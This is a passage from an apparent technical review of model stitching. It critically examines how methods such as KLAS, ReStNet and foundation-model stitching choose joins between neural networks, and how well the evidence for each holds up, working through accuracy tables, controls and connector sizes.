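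A stronger alternative predictor would be each hybrid's accuracy with a least-squares map and no further training. Balogh and Jelasity recommend this measure because in their tests it was consistently good at tracking how much category information a linear probe could read from a layer. Sanyal and colleagues reverse this conclusion when they cite it, saying that Balogh and Jelasity favour stitching layers trained on the task. The table includes only the size of the least-squares error, which doesn't always reflect how good the hybrid's answers are. Testing each hybrid would need only one extra pass over some test images. In SN-Netv2, the relative strength of the two stitching directions was largely the same before and after training, so accuracy before training may well be informative.

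The fairest test of KLAS's block selection keeps SN-Net's anchors and changes only the joins.

| Family | Joins in SN-Net | Joins in KLAS | Joins in both | Area, SN-Net | Area, KLAS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeiT | 68 | 66 | 40 | 0.731 | 0.743 |
| Swin | 38 | 38 | 28 | 0.835 | 0.842 |

These gains are small. In Swin, better blocks raised the area by 0.007, while the full method, which also changes the anchors, raised it by 0.06. The figures don't include a measure of variation between training runs. Reducing the number of buckets in KLAS from 20 to 10 changed the area by 0.005.

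The area is also hard to interpret. If it were the average accuracy over the range of compute, 0.895 would mean 89.5%, but Sanyal and colleagues report an average of 83.76% for the same Swin hybrids. The accuracy figures are easier to judge: across the ImageNet experiments, KLAS was at most 1.21 percentage points more accurate than SN-Net at the same compute. On ADE20K segmentation, its hybrids scored 0.1 to 0.9 points higher than SN-Net's at three similar sizes.

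The joins that both methods chose suggest that depth accounts for much of what KLAS measures. The divergence was generally lowest between blocks at similar depths, as SN-Net's rule assumes. KLAS improves on the rule by adjusting the matches to the anchors' weights, so it may select different pairs if the anchors are retrained.

### Does fine-tuning hide poor fits?

Sanyal and colleagues measured every hybrid after full fine-tuning. In the DeRy experiments, full fine-tuning had removed most of the differences in accuracy between the frozen hybrids. A score could therefore predict the initial fit very well, and choosing blocks by that score could still make little difference to the final accuracy.

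A test with frozen blocks would be more informative. Pan and colleagues found that training only the stitching layers worked for some DeiT hybrids but not others, so there are differences to predict. KLAS might be much more useful with frozen blocks than its small gains after fine-tuning suggest.

One result, however, suggests that fine-tuning doesn't erase all the differences in fit, since the stitch score still predicted how much accuracy hybrids lost. For hybrids in the Swin family, Sanyal and colleagues found a correlation of 0.84 between the stitch score and the accuracy lost relative to the target, compared with 0.42 for the squared difference between activations and 0.28 for CKA.

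The size of the hybrids could explain part of that correlation. A hybrid that takes most of its blocks from Swin-Ti is smaller than one that takes most from Swin-B, and it will usually lose more accuracy however well the parts fit. If the stitch score also tends to rise as the join moves deeper into the source, the score and the accuracy loss will be correlated for that reason alone. An engineer with a fixed budget chooses between hybrids of similar size, and so needs the correlation within each bucket, which Sanyal and colleagues don't report.

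### Shared representations or shared answers?

The probes learn from labels, so the stitch score measures whether two blocks support similar predictions. Probes on two blocks could give the same probabilities for cat and dog even if one block relied mainly on fur texture and the other on ear shape. The divergence between the predictions would be zero, although the blocks' activations had little in common beyond what the probes used.

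With 1,000 categories, the probabilities show a block's top answer and also the wrong answers to which it assigns relatively high probability, such as a similar breed of dog. Two blocks with matching probabilities probably share a good deal of visual information, but the score doesn't measure whether they share anything that the labels leave out.

Sanyal and colleagues retrained the probes with shuffled labels to test whether the labels mattered, and the score's correlation with lost accuracy fell from 0.84 to 0.19. When they computed CKA within each category and averaged the results, its correlation rose from 0.28 to 0.51. They conclude that labels are essential for choosing joins.

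The shuffled-label test is weaker evidence than it looks. A probe trained on random labels can't learn a rule that applies to new images, so its predictions on them are mostly noise. Their failure doesn't show that the structure of the activations is unimportant. The improvement in CKA is more convincing because it uses the same activations and adds only information about which images belong together.

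Shared answers may be enough for a hybrid that has to perform the task its parents learned. They are less useful as a general measure of compatibility, because two networks trained for different tasks may have no labels in common. One would have to choose a task before the score meant anything, and the same two networks could fit well for one task and badly for another.

### ReStNet's case for CKA

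*ReStNet* uses no labels to choose its joins. It runs 256 images through both networks, computes CKA for every pair of layers, and averages the scores over five repeats. It then picks the highest-scoring pair that keeps the hybrid within a limit on the number of weights. The larger model supplies the early layers, the reverse of KLAS. The borrowed layers stay frozen.

The hybrids performed well on several small datasets, and a few scored slightly above both parents. On CIFAR-10, two older convolutional networks, VGG11 and VGG19, reached 92.3% and 93.9% accuracy. Hybrids with VGG19's early layers reached 93.3% to 93.9%, and those with ResNet-34's early layers reached 92.5% to 95.1%. On DTD, a set of texture photographs, DeiT-S scored 70.5% and Swin-B 77.1%, while their hybrids scored 72.0% to 77.7%.

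Good hybrids alone don't show that CKA is a good way to choose joins, because other joins might have worked equally well. *ReStNet* therefore also compares joins with different CKA values, in both convolutional networks and transformers, and reports that accuracy consistently rose with CKA. But it gives no correlation coefficient and doesn't compare these joins with ones chosen simply by depth. As in the Swin correlation, moving the join also changes the hybrid's size and its share of layers from the better parent.

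CKA can't fully explain which blocks fit together, because it gives two layers the same score in either direction, while the accuracy of the hybrid can depend on which network comes first. *ReStNet* tested four joins between ResNet-34 and VGG11 on CIFAR-10 in each direction, and the weight counts imply that it used the same pairs of layers both ways. Hybrids that started in ResNet-34 were 2.8 to 9.3 points more accurate. The pair with the smallest stitching layer had the largest gap, with 92.5% accuracy starting in ResNet-34 and 83.2% starting in VGG11. The less accurate hybrid contained nearly all of ResNet-34. KL divergence does depend on direction, but KLAS was tested only from small networks to large ones.

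The frozen layers make these results better evidence of compatibility than KLAS's, but the stitching layers were often large. In most of the convolutional hybrids, their weight counts match those of 3 × 3 convolutions. One such layer has 512 × 512 × 9 = 2.36 million weights, about a fifth of its hybrid's total. The counts for the transformer hybrids suggest that a new final classifier was trained as well. Training lasted 150 epochs for convolutional hybrids and 300 for the others, so the trained parts had plenty of time to make up for a poor match.

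Full fine-tuning added little for five hybrids of VGG19 and VGG11. Training every weight changed their accuracy by −0.1 to +0.8 points compared with training only the stitching layer. The two parent networks had similar designs and had both already been trained on CIFAR-10, so they were easier to join than many of DeRy's blocks.

### Is the target's accuracy a ceiling?

KLAS assumes that a hybrid can't be more accurate than its target. The ReStNet hybrids show that this assumption fails when the larger model comes first. Hybrids that started with ResNet-34's early layers and ended with VGG11's later layers reached 95.1% accuracy, almost 3 points above VGG11 itself. Better early layers can evidently give later layers more useful activations than they received in their original network.

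Sanyal and colleagues join only from a smaller network to a larger one, where the assumption is more plausible. The available exceptions are tiny. One of SN-Net's DeiT hybrids scored 0.1 points above its target. A hybrid of ResNet-18 and Swin-Ti in *ReStNet* scored 99.72% on Imagenette, a set of ten ImageNet categories, compared with 99.49% for Swin-Ti. The difference is nine images in the usual test set of 3,925. The ceiling therefore seems roughly right for small-to-large hybrids, but the construction doesn't guarantee it. KLAS doesn't use the target's accuracy to calculate the stitch score, so it could still choose good joins if the ceiling were wrong.

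### Why do KLAS and ReStNet disagree about CKA?

The two systems tested CKA under very different conditions.

| | KLAS | ReStNet |
|---|---|---|
| Direction | Small to large | Large to small |
| Borrowed blocks | Fine-tuned | Frozen |
| Training | 50 epochs, shared by all hybrids | 150 or 300 epochs per hybrid |
| Test of CKA | Swin on ImageNet | Convolutional networks and transformers on small datasets |
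| Result for CKA | Correlation of 0.28 with lost accuracy | Accuracy rose with CKA, no coefficient given |

Network architecture may explain some of the disagreement. CKA was less reliable for transformers in Balogh and Jelasity's layer-matching test, and *ReStNet* gives its most detailed results for convolutional networks. But *ReStNet* reports the same trend for transformers, so architecture can't explain all of the disagreement.

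Freezing the blocks is another plausible reason. A frozen tail cannot adapt to the stitching layer's output, so a good initial match should matter more than it does when the tail is trained. CKA may therefore predict reasonably well which blocks will fit together if they stay frozen, but poorly if the whole hybrid is fine-tuned.

One could test this by applying CKA, the stitch score and a simple depth rule to the same joins, in both convolutional networks and transformers. Each join would need testing in both directions, first with only a least-squares map, then with a trained stitching layer, and finally with full fine-tuning. Comparing only hybrids that use similar compute would remove the effect of size. If CKA ranked the frozen hybrids well but not the fine-tuned ones, the two sets of results would be consistent. If the depth rule did equally well throughout, neither score would measure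 much about compatibility beyond the blocks' positions.

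## Can foundation models be joined with their weights frozen?

Foundation models are large networks trained on broad data and meant for reuse on many tasks. In *Revisiting Model Stitching in the Foundation Model Era*, Mai, Zhang and colleagues (2026) joined pairs of image foundation models. They froze every block taken from the models and trained only a stitching layer and a linear classifier. The test is demanding because the models were trained on different data with different objectives and can't adapt to each other.

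### The four models

| Model | Training data | What training rewarded |
|---|---|---|
| DINOv2 | 142 million web images, no text | Similar outputs for different crops of one image |
| DINOv3 | A large collection of images from several domains, no text | Much the same, with an added term that stabilises fine detail |
| CLIP | 400 million images with captions | Matching each image to its own caption |
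| SigLIP 2 | Web images with text in many languages | Matching images to text, plus captioning, filling in masked parts and a DINO-like objective |

The models vary less in design. All four are the large version of the standard vision transformer, with 24 layers and 1,024 numbers per token. The researchers chose image sizes that give every model the same 24 × 24 grid of patches. The stitching layer therefore never resizes a grid or changes the number of values per token, and every join connects layer n of the source to layer n + 1 of the target.

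The default stitching layer is a two-layer perceptron, which applies a linear map, replaces negative numbers with zero, and then applies another linear map. It processes each token separately. If the first map's output is also 1,024 numbers wide, the layer has about 2.1 million weights, compared with roughly 300 million in each model.

Most of the experiments use fMoW, a set of satellite images showing 62 kinds of land use, such as ports and hospitals. Mai and colleagues used 14,260 images for training and 1,612 for testing. With so few test images, an accuracy near 70% has a standard error of about 1.1 percentage points.

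### Three targets for the stitching layer

As before, H is the source's head, S is the stitching layer and T is the target's tail. G(x) stands for the activations that the target itself computes at the join for an image x. One can train S to reproduce the target's activations at the join, which is called layer feature matching:

error = mean of ‖S(H(x)) − G(x)‖²

SN-Net's least-squares maps have the same goal, but a perceptron has no closed-form solution and needs ordinary training. The alternative that Mai and colleagues propose is final feature matching, which compares the activations at the end of the network:

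error = mean of ‖T(S(H(x))) − T(G(x))‖²

T(G(x)) is simply the intact target's final output for every patch, before any classifier. Neither kind of matching needs labels. Task training does, because it optimises the hybrid's answers directly:

error = mean of ℓ(C(T(S(H(x)))), y)

Here C is the classifier, y is the correct category, and ℓ is the cross-entropy, which is minus the logarithm of the probability that the hybrid gives to y.

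*Grounding Functional Similarity by Invariance-Aware Model Stitching* (Athanasiadis, Karmush and Felsberg, 2025) uses a related objective that matches the target's activations at every layer from the join to the layer before the final output. It divides each layer's error by the size of the target's activations, so that layers with large activations don't dominate, and then averages the errors.

### Why early joins are difficult

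A transformer layer turns its input x into x + F(x). A small error e in x therefore becomes approximately (I + J)e, where I leaves e unchanged and J contains the derivatives of F. After a join at layer 2, the error still has 22 frozen layers to go through:

final error ≈ (I + J₂₄) … (I + J₄)(I + J₃)e

If every layer enlarged the error by 30%, the error would be about 320 times as large at the end, but only 1.7 times as large if the join were at layer 22. Real layers enlarge errors in some directions and shrink them in others, so the direction of an error can matter more than its size.

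Mai and colleagues measured the error at the join and at the end of the network in hybrids with SigLIP 2 as the source and DINOv2 as the target. Layer matching left errors of only about 0.001 at the join but much larger ones at the end, especially for early joins. Final matching greatly reduced the error at the end, while the error at the join stayed about as small as before. It probably did this by moving the remaining error into directions that the later layers don't enlarge.

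The same frozen layers make it hard to train an early stitching layer on the task. The training signal travels backwards from the classifier through all 22 layers, which stretch it in some directions and shrink it in others. Suppose changing one setting of the stitching layer by 1 changes the output by 10, and changing another by 1 changes the output by only 0.1. If training minimizes half the squared error, plain gradient descent becomes unstable when its step size exceeds 0.02. At that step size, the error due to the second setting takes about 3,500 steps to halve.

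Mai and colleagues used AdamW, which reduces this problem by adjusting the step size for each weight. But they stopped training after five epochs (about 560 steps) without improvement, which could end a slow run too early. Labels also give the layer little guidance, because each image has only one label, whereas final matching supplies a target for every number in a 576 × 1,024 table of activations.

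### Results on satellite images

The table gives accuracy after task training from three starting points. The arrow runs from source to target.

| Hybrid and starting point | Layer 2 | 6 | 10 | 14 | 18 | 22 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv2 → SigLIP 2, random | 25.1% | 39.4% | 52.6% | 62.3% | 68.6% | 68.6% |
| DINOv2 → SigLIP 2, layer matching | 33.1% | 57.8% | 59.3% | 67.3% | 68.4% | 70.3% |
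| DINOv2 → SigLIP 2, final matching | 51.7% | 55.8% | 59.3% | 68.0% | 72.0% | 71.8% |
| SigLIP 2 → DINOv2, random | 38.7% | 50.7% | 58.3% | 64.4% | 70.4% | 70.1% |
| SigLIP 2 → DINOv2, layer matching | 35.8% | 51.8% | 59.2% | 69.4% | 70.2% | 72.1% |
| SigLIP 2 → DINOv2, final matching | 53.8% | 53.8% | 61.9% | 69.6% | 70.4% | 72.2% |

Three of these figures differ between tables or versions of the paper. The third-row figures for layers 6 and 10 also appear as 59.8% and 61.1%, and the 50.7% in the fourth row also appears as 56.7%.

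For comparison, linear probes on the intact models reach 46.7% for DINOv2 and 53.5% for SigLIP 2. Task training from a random start is far worse than either when the join is at layer 2. Final matching raises the accuracy of the DINOv2 → SigLIP 2 hybrid at that layer from 25.1% to 51.7%. Its advantage over layer matching mostly disappears at deeper joins, as expected if the difficulty comes from the number of frozen layers after the join.

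The join at layer 2 failed mainly because of the training. The same hybrid had already reached 49.4% with layer matching and only a linear classifier trained on top, but task training from that point lowered this to 33.1%. Task training evidently damaged a usable conversion in the stitching layer, perhaps because the learning rates were too high for such an early join.

Balogh and Jelasity warned that task training can produce activations unlike those the target network normally receives. Mai and colleagues expect final matching to reduce this risk by starting the stitching layer close to a faithful conversion, but they don't report how far the activations moved during later task training.

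### Hybrids made without labels

The results before task training are better evidence of compatibility, because the stitching layer could not yet have learned the task from labels. The table shows linear-probe results for hybrids after final matching alone.

| Hybrid | Intact target | Layer 2 | 6 | 10 | 14 | 18 | 22 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv2 → SigLIP 2 | 53.5% | 51.4% | 53.1% | 56.1% | 51.0% | 55.7% | 54.7% |
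| SigLIP 2 → DINOv2 | 46.7% | 46.4% | 47.1% | 43.3% | 47.3% | 48.8% | 50.8% |

At every depth, the hybrid came within 3.4 points of its target or beat it. These two models are therefore compatible by the usual definition, which requires a hybrid to roughly match its target with all borrowed weights frozen. Layer matching also came fairly close when SigLIP 2 was the target, with 45.3% to 51.0%, but when DINOv2 was the target, it reached only 26.9% to 32.4% for the three earliest joins. The same pair of models can look compatible or incompatible depending on how the stitching layer is trained.

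Mai and colleagues find that hybrids are more accurate when SigLIP 2 is the target, and conclude that joining a weaker source to a stronger target works better. The training method probably explains this result, since final matching trains each hybrid to imitate its target, and SigLIP 2 is the better model to imitate here.

### Is a linear map enough?

A perceptron can make more complicated conversions than a linear map, so a hybrid that needs a perceptron is weaker evidence that the two models were already compatible. Mai and colleagues also tried a linear stitching layer and a third option, which uses the source's own layer n with small trainable low-rank corrections (LoRA). They trained all three with final matching first and then on the task.

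| Hybrid and stitching layer | Layer 2 | 6 | 10 | 14 | 18 | 22 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv2 → SigLIP 2, linear | 26.1% | 54.3% | 59.5% | 66.5% | 69.1% | 69.6% |
| DINOv2 → SigLIP 2, perceptron | 51.7% | 55.8% | 59.3% | 68.0% | 72.0% | 71.8% |
| DINOv2 → SigLIP 2, LoRA | 49.1% | 49.4% | 57.4% | 61.7% | 67.7% | 67.3% |
| SigLIP 2 → DINOv2, linear | 50.3% | 56.4% | 60.0% | 65.7% | 69.6% | 71.9% |
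| SigLIP 2 → DINOv2, perceptron | 53.8% | 53.8% | 61.9% | 69.6% | 70.4% | 72.2% |
| SigLIP 2 → DINOv2, LoRA | 48.3% | 56.2% | 62.4% | 65.3% | 66.2% | 65.0% |

The linear map does badly in only one case, from DINOv2 to SigLIP 2 at layer 2, where it scores 26.1% against the perceptron's 51.7%. In the other direction at the same layer, it scores 50.3% against 53.8%. From layer 6 onwards, the linear map is never more than 4 points behind and is sometimes ahead, so a linear map can match the two models' activations fairly well over most of their depth.

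The one bad result could mean that joining DINOv2's earliest activations to SigLIP 2 requires a non-linear conversion. It could also be another failed training run, since 26.1% is close to the 25.1% that the perceptron reached from a random start. Repeating the run with several seeds would help show which explanation is right. Non-linear conversions do help with some unusual joins. Traft (2026) used them in *Bridging Large Gaps in Neural Network Representations with Model Stitching* to connect layers at very different depths.

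The LoRA option did worst at the deeper joins, although it is the only one of the three that lets tokens exchange information. Mai and colleagues suggest that a little mismatch may be useful, because the source would add nothing if the stitching layer reproduced the target's activations exactly. A simpler possibility is that low-rank corrections to a frozen layer can't change its output enough.

### The self-stitch control

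The 71.8% at layer 22 is 18.3 points above the better linear probe. To find out how much of that gain came from the added layer, Mai and colleagues inserted the same perceptron at the same depth into DINOv2 and SigLIP 2 separately and trained it on the same task. DINOv2 then reached 69.9% at layer 22, so 16.4 of the 18.3 points can be gained without stitching.

| Model | Linear probe | Layer 6 | 14 | 18 | 22 |
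|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv2 → DINOv2 | 46.7% | 41.5% | 59.7% | 68.2% | 69.9% |
| SigLIP 2 → SigLIP 2 | 53.5% | 50.5% | 62.0% | 69.4% | 68.9% |
| DINOv2 → SigLIP 2 | – | 55.8% | 68.0% | 72.0% | 71.8% |
| SigLIP 2 → DINOv2 | – | 53.8% | 69.6% | 70.4% | 72.2% |

The hybrids beat both self-stitched models at all four depths. Mai and colleagues conclude that the models really are compatible, and that stitching combines their complementary strengths. How strongly the results support this depends on where the models are joined.

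The self-stitched control is a weak baseline at layer 6. A stitching layer that copied its input would preserve each model's accuracy, 46.7% or 53.5%. A wide enough perceptron can copy its input almost exactly by adding a constant large enough to make every number positive, then subtracting it at the end, but the trained self-stitched models scored only 41.5% and 50.5%. The hybrids may have beaten them only because the hybrids' stitching layers happened to train better. One hybrid beats SigLIP 2's plain linear probe by 2.3 points, and the other beats it by 0.3 points, or about five test images.

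At layer 22, the control is much stronger, but the hybrid keeps only two of the target's 24 layers, so it is almost entirely the source model with a trained perceptron near the end. Its margins over the better control are also small. The SigLIP 2 → DINOv2 hybrid was right on 163 images that self-stitched DINOv2 got wrong, and wrong on 126 that self-stitched DINOv2 got right, a net gain of 37 images, or about 2.2 standard errors. In the other direction, the gain was 31 images, or 2.0 standard errors. Neither standard error includes variation between training runs.

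The predictions at layer 22 also show how much the source dominates. On 313 images, exactly one of the two self-stitched models was right. The SigLIP 2 → DINOv2 hybrid matched SigLIP 2 in being right or wrong on 202 of those images and matched DINOv2 on the other 111. With the order reversed, the hybrid matched DINOv2 on 188 and SigLIP 2 on 125. Still, each hybrid was right on 62% of the 313 images, compared with 52% for the better single model, so the last two layers and the stitching layer also contributed.

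The strongest evidence comes from stitching at layer 14, where ten layers of the target remain. There, the self-stitched models did much better than their own linear probes, and the hybrids beat the better control by 6.0 and 7.6 points. Even the hybrids with linear stitching layers, at 66.5% and 65.7%, beat the controls, which used more flexible perceptrons. The hybrids trained without labels also came close to their targets at this depth. By contrast, DeRy's earlier frozen hybrids were never as accurate as good intact models of their size.

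### Compatible or complementary?

Two models can fit together without each supplying something the other lacks, and results for all four models help to separate these two properties. The tables give accuracy on the satellite images for joins at layers 14 and 22, with the self-stitched models on the diagonal. Mai and colleagues don't report results for the pair of CLIP and DINOv3.

| Source, joined at layer 14 | Target DINOv2 | Target DINOv3 | Target SigLIP 2 | Target CLIP |
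|---|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv2 | 59.7% | 65.0% | 68.0% | 68.1% |
| DINOv3 | 67.2% | 63.9% | 69.4% | – |
| SigLIP 2 | 69.6% | 67.0% | 62.0% | 70.7% |
| CLIP | 65.8% | – | 68.9% | 63.1% |

| Source, joined at layer 22 | Target DINOv2 | Target DINOv3 | Target SigLIP 2 | Target CLIP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv2 | 69.9% | 70.3% | 71.8% | 71.9% |
| DINOv3 | 72.0% | 69.0% | 72.4% | – |
| SigLIP 2 | 72.2% | 69.3% | 68.9% | 71.9% |
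| CLIP | 64.0% | – | 62.9% | 60.7% |

At layer 14, all ten hybrids beat both of their self-stitched parents, outscoring the better one by 1.1 to 7.6 points. This is broad support for compatibility across different data and objectives.

However, the pattern is almost too consistent for complementary strengths to explain. In both tables, every source model's early layers work better with any other model's later layers than with its own. This holds in both directions for DINOv2 and CLIP. Self-stitching may be at a disadvantage in training, as it clearly was at layer 6. Final matching gives a self-stitched model nothing to learn except to copy its input, and that may be a poor starting point for the task.

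One could check this by stitching two DINOv2 models trained from different seeds. They would share the same training data and objective, so they should have few complementary strengths. If their hybrid also beat self-stitched DINOv2 by several points, most of the gain would come from the training procedure.

Results on other tasks are also less favourable to the stronger claim. Mai and colleagues ran tests on 106 species of butterflies and moths from iNaturalist, on 102 aircraft models, and on ADE20K segmentation, which they scored by mIoU.

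| Task and join | Better self-stitched model | DINOv2 → SigLIP 2 | SigLIP 2 → DINOv2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Butterflies and moths, layer 14 | 88.5% | 89.1% | 88.9% |
| Butterflies and moths, layer 22 | 91.2% | 92.8% | 91.9% |
| Aircraft, layer 14 | 88.1% | 87.6% | 89.0% |
| Aircraft, layer 22 | 91.2% | 92.4% | 91.0% |
| ADE20K, layer 14 | 44.5 | 44.9 | 49.0 |
| ADE20K, layer 22 | 50.9 | 51.2 | 51.4 |

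Mai and colleagues say that the hybrids consistently beat the controls, but two of the aircraft hybrids score slightly below them. At layer 14, the gains are large on satellite images but less than a point on the other two classification tasks. Only the SigLIP 2 → DINOv2 hybrid has a large gain on segmentation. These results fit well with the idea that the models are compatible, since joining them barely reduces performance. They give little reason to expect a hybrid to be much better than one well-adapted model.

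### When CLIP comes first

CLIP works well as a target but badly as a source for late joins. At layer 22, CLIP → DINOv2 reaches 64.0%, compared with 69.9% for self-stitched DINOv2, while DINOv2 → CLIP reaches 71.9%. Mai and colleagues explain that CLIP is the weaker model here and may discard details that the target can't recover.

CLIP's linear probe scores 46.4%, almost the same as DINOv2's 46.7%, so CLIP isn't weaker by every measure. The loss seems to happen between layers 14 and 18, where self-stitched CLIP falls from 63.1% to 59.6% while the other three models improve. Hybrids that switch from CLIP to another model at layer 14 beat both parents, but those that switch at layer 18 don't. CLIP was trained to match images to captions, which rarely mention the details that distinguish one kind of satellite image from another, so training may have done little to preserve those details in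 its later layers.

Early joins have exceptions too. At layer 6, DINOv3 → SigLIP 2 reaches only 45.0%, compared with 50.5% for self-stitched SigLIP 2, and DINOv3 → DINOv2 is slightly worse than self-stitched DINOv3. But DINOv3 is a good source at layers 14 and 22, so a model's general quality doesn't determine how well its early layers can be joined.

### Stitching layers for general use

Mai and colleagues trained each of these stitching layers on images from the task they tested it on. They therefore also trained stitching layers on about 1.1 million general images from the training set of LLaVA-1.5, a language model that answers questions about pictures. For these, they used final matching at layer 22 and then trained only a linear classifier for each task.

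| Hybrid and test images | Stitching layer trained on task images | Trained on general images |
|---|---|---|
| DINOv2 → SigLIP 2, satellite | 54.7% | 53.8% |
| SigLIP 2 → DINOv2, satellite | 50.8% | 50.0% |
| DINOv2 → SigLIP 2, butterflies and moths | 77.3% | 77.5% |
| SigLIP 2 → DINOv2, butterflies and moths | 75.5% | 77.7% |

The general layers did about as well as the specialised ones, so a layer could be trained once and reused for many tasks. This also suggests that the match between the models isn't specific to one set of images. The test covers only layer 22, though, where the stitching layer's output passes through just two more layers of the target. Repeating the experiment at layer 14 would be a much stronger test of compatibility.

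### The Stitch Tree

Some systems that answer questions about images run several vision models at once, because each captures different information. MoF-LLaVA, for example, passes the outputs of both CLIP and DINOv2 to a language model. Running the second vision model doubles the computation needed to process the image. Mai and colleagues designed the VFM (vision foundation model) Stitch Tree to reduce this computation. All the models share one model's early layers. The network branches at a chosen depth, and a stitching layer on each new branch converts the shared activations for another model's later layers.

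Systems of this kind usually take the output of a vision model's 23rd layer. With k models that branch after layer n, the extra cost relative to one model is

(k − 1) × (23 − n) / 23

leaving out the small stitching layers. Two models that branch after layer 22 need one extra layer, or 4.3%. Branching after layer 14 takes nine extra layers, or 39%. With four models, the extra cost is 117% for a branch after layer 14, compared with 300% for running them all separately. On one A100 graphics card, the four-model tree took 43.9 milliseconds per image instead of 96.2.

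Mai and colleagues tested a tree of CLIP and DINOv2 with a 3-billion-parameter language model on two sets of questions about images, VQAv2 and MME.

| Benchmark | CLIP alone | Tree, branching at 22 | Tree, branching at 14 | Both models in full |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VQAv2, yes/no | 91.75 | 92.12 | 92.54 | 92.72 |
| VQAv2, numbers | 58.74 | 59.21 | 60.69 | 61.64 |
| VQAv2, other | 69.00 | 69.15 | 69.88 | 70.30 |
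| MME, perception | 1,418.5 | 1,451.6 | 1,474.4 | 1,460.3 |
| MME, cognition | 277.1 | 305.7 | 301.8 | 311.8 |

They express each result as a share of the gain from adding the whole second model, then average over the five rows. The tree with one extra layer achieves 45% of the gain, and the tree with nine achieves 84%. The smaller tree's share varies widely between the benchmarks. It is 38%, 16% and 12% on the three VQAv2 rows and about 80% on the two MME rows. The larger tree's results are more even, with 67% to 81% on VQAv2.

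The tree seems a practical way to save computation, especially with nine extra layers. It is weaker evidence of compatibility than the frozen classifiers, because the standard LLaVA-1.5 recipe also trains the language model, which can learn to use imperfect visual features. The language model also receives a second set of visual features, which might help even if they came from CLIP. A tree whose second branch used CLIP's later layers would show how much of the gain depends on DINOv2.

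## How different can the joined parts be?

The four image foundation models had learned from different data with different objectives, but their shapes matched exactly, and every join linked layers at neighbouring depths. Other researchers have worked without these similarities, joining early layers to late ones, convolutional networks to transformers, networks from different hospitals, and a model of brain signals to a model of heart signals. A plain stitching layer does not work for some of these joins, so the researchers built more complex connectors. If a connector has to grow as the networks become less alike, its size might be a measure of how different they are.

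### Distant layers and different architectures

In *Model Stitching*, Hernandez, Dangovski and colleagues (2023) extended the stitching test to layers of different shapes in networks of different architectures. Pan and colleagues joined ResNet-18 to Swin-Ti in the same year, but let the borrowed weights change. Traft kept all the existing weights frozen and tested difficult joins, joining very low layers to very high ones and one architecture to another. Good performance on these joins required three changes to the usual method.

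One change is to resize the grid by interpolation, which computes each value on the new grid as a weighted average of nearby values on the old one. Along one dimension, if neighbouring positions hold 2 and 6, a point a quarter of the way from the first to the second gets 0.75 × 2 + 0.25 × 6 = 3. Suppose the source is ResNet-50 up to the end of its second stage, which outputs a 28 × 28 grid with 512 numbers at each position. The target is the last stage of Swin-Tiny, which takes a 7 × 7 grid with 768 numbers at each position. Interpolation needs no trained weights, but going from 784 positions to 49 discards a lot of spatial detail.

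Traft also made the connectors, which the paper calls adapters, non-linear. Late features can depend on early ones in ways that no linear map can reproduce. Imagine a late feature that should be 1 when exactly one of two early features, x and y, is present, and 0 otherwise. For any weighted sum plus a constant, the outputs for "both" and "neither" must add up to the same total as the outputs for "only x" and "only y". Here the totals are 0 and 2, so no linear map fits. With one non-linear step it becomes easy:

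max(0, x + y) − 2 · max(0, x + y − 1)

Non-linear connectors can get large, and Traft's remaining change, the bottleneck, keeps them cheap. A bottleneck connector first maps the source's numbers to a short list and then expands the list to the target's width. For the join from 512 numbers to 768, the weight counts (leaving out constants) would be:

| Connector | Calculation | Weights |
|---|---|---|
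| One linear map | 512 × 768 | 393,216 |
| Two maps, middle width 768 | 768 × (512 + 768) | 983,040 |
| Two maps, middle width 128 | 128 × (512 + 768) | 163,840 |

The bottleneck version is the smallest of the three, but only 128 numbers per position get through it.

With these changes, Traft joined the lower layers of a ResNet-50 to the upper layers of a Swin-Tiny and reported ImageNet accuracy near that of the original models. DeRy's frozen hybrid, which also switched from ResNet blocks to Swin blocks but used a 1 × 1 stitching layer, reached 60.5%. The comparison is loose because the blocks and the depths of the joins were different, but it suggests that the plain linear connector was part of the reason for DeRy's lower accuracy.

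### When does a connector replace the layers it skips?

If a connector joins layer 2 of a network to layer 20 of the same network, it has nothing to translate, and the ideal connector would compute whatever layers 3 to 19 compute. If the late layers come from another network, the connector has to make up for the skipped layers and also translate between the two networks. The hybrid's accuracy doesn't show how much of each the connector did.

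Alain and Bengio's linear probes were far more accurate at the end of ResNet-50 than at the end of its second stage, which gives an idea of how much processing a skip can leave out. A linear connector can't make up that difference alone, so any improvement has to come from the frozen layers after the join. A non-linear connector can learn some of the skipped processing, especially if it is trained on labels.

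Balogh and Jelasity found that training a join on the task can make very distant layers look more similar than layers in corresponding positions. Good accuracy from such a join is therefore poor evidence that the two layers represent an image the same way.

Size gives a rough bound on how much a connector can replace. Swin-Tiny's third stage has six blocks with about 1.8 million weights each. A connector with 163,840 weights could hardly reproduce everything those blocks compute, though it might reproduce enough of it to classify images. Two controls would say more:

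- Put a classifier directly after the connector and leave out the target's layers. If accuracy hardly drops, the connector was doing most of the work.
- Bridge the same gap in depth inside the target network alone. If that takes as large a connector as the hybrid does, the cost comes from the skipped layers and not from any difference between the two networks.

Without the second control, a join from early ResNet layers to late Swin layers mixes two kinds of distance, depth and architecture.

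### Networks trained on separate data

Hospitals often can't share patient images, but they can share trained networks. In *Sharing Knowledge without Sharing Data*, Guijt, Thierens and colleagues (2025) asked whether two such networks could be combined after training. They used two pairs of datasets. The first pair contains pelvic MRI scans, from 185 patients in Leiden and 68 in Amsterdam, and the task is to outline the rectum and the sigmoid colon. The second contains frames from endoscopy videos, 1,000 from HyperKvasir and 612 from CVC-ClinicDB, and the task is to outline polyps. Each network was trained on only one dataset.

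The data are separate but fairly similar, so the experiment follows SN-Net's advice to join models from one training domain. The architectures are also similar. A tool called nnUNet designed all the networks using the U-Net pattern, which processes an image at several scales and has branches that split and rejoin.

Because of the branches, one can't simply match the third layer of one network to the third layer of the other. Guijt and colleagues instead give each layer a progress value *p*, the length of the longest path from the input to that layer divided by the length of the longest path from input to output that runs through it. A pair of layers *a* and *b* then scores

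1 − c(pₐ − p_b)²

where c is a constant between 0 and 1. Pairs of layers where branches split or rejoin get a bonus. An algorithm originally designed for comparing strings of text then picks the set of pairs with a high total score, keeping the order the same in both networks. The order matters because the stitching layers run in both directions. If layer 5 of network A fed network B from layer 2 onwards, and layer 6 of B fed A from layer 3 onwards, each of the two layers would need the other's result first.

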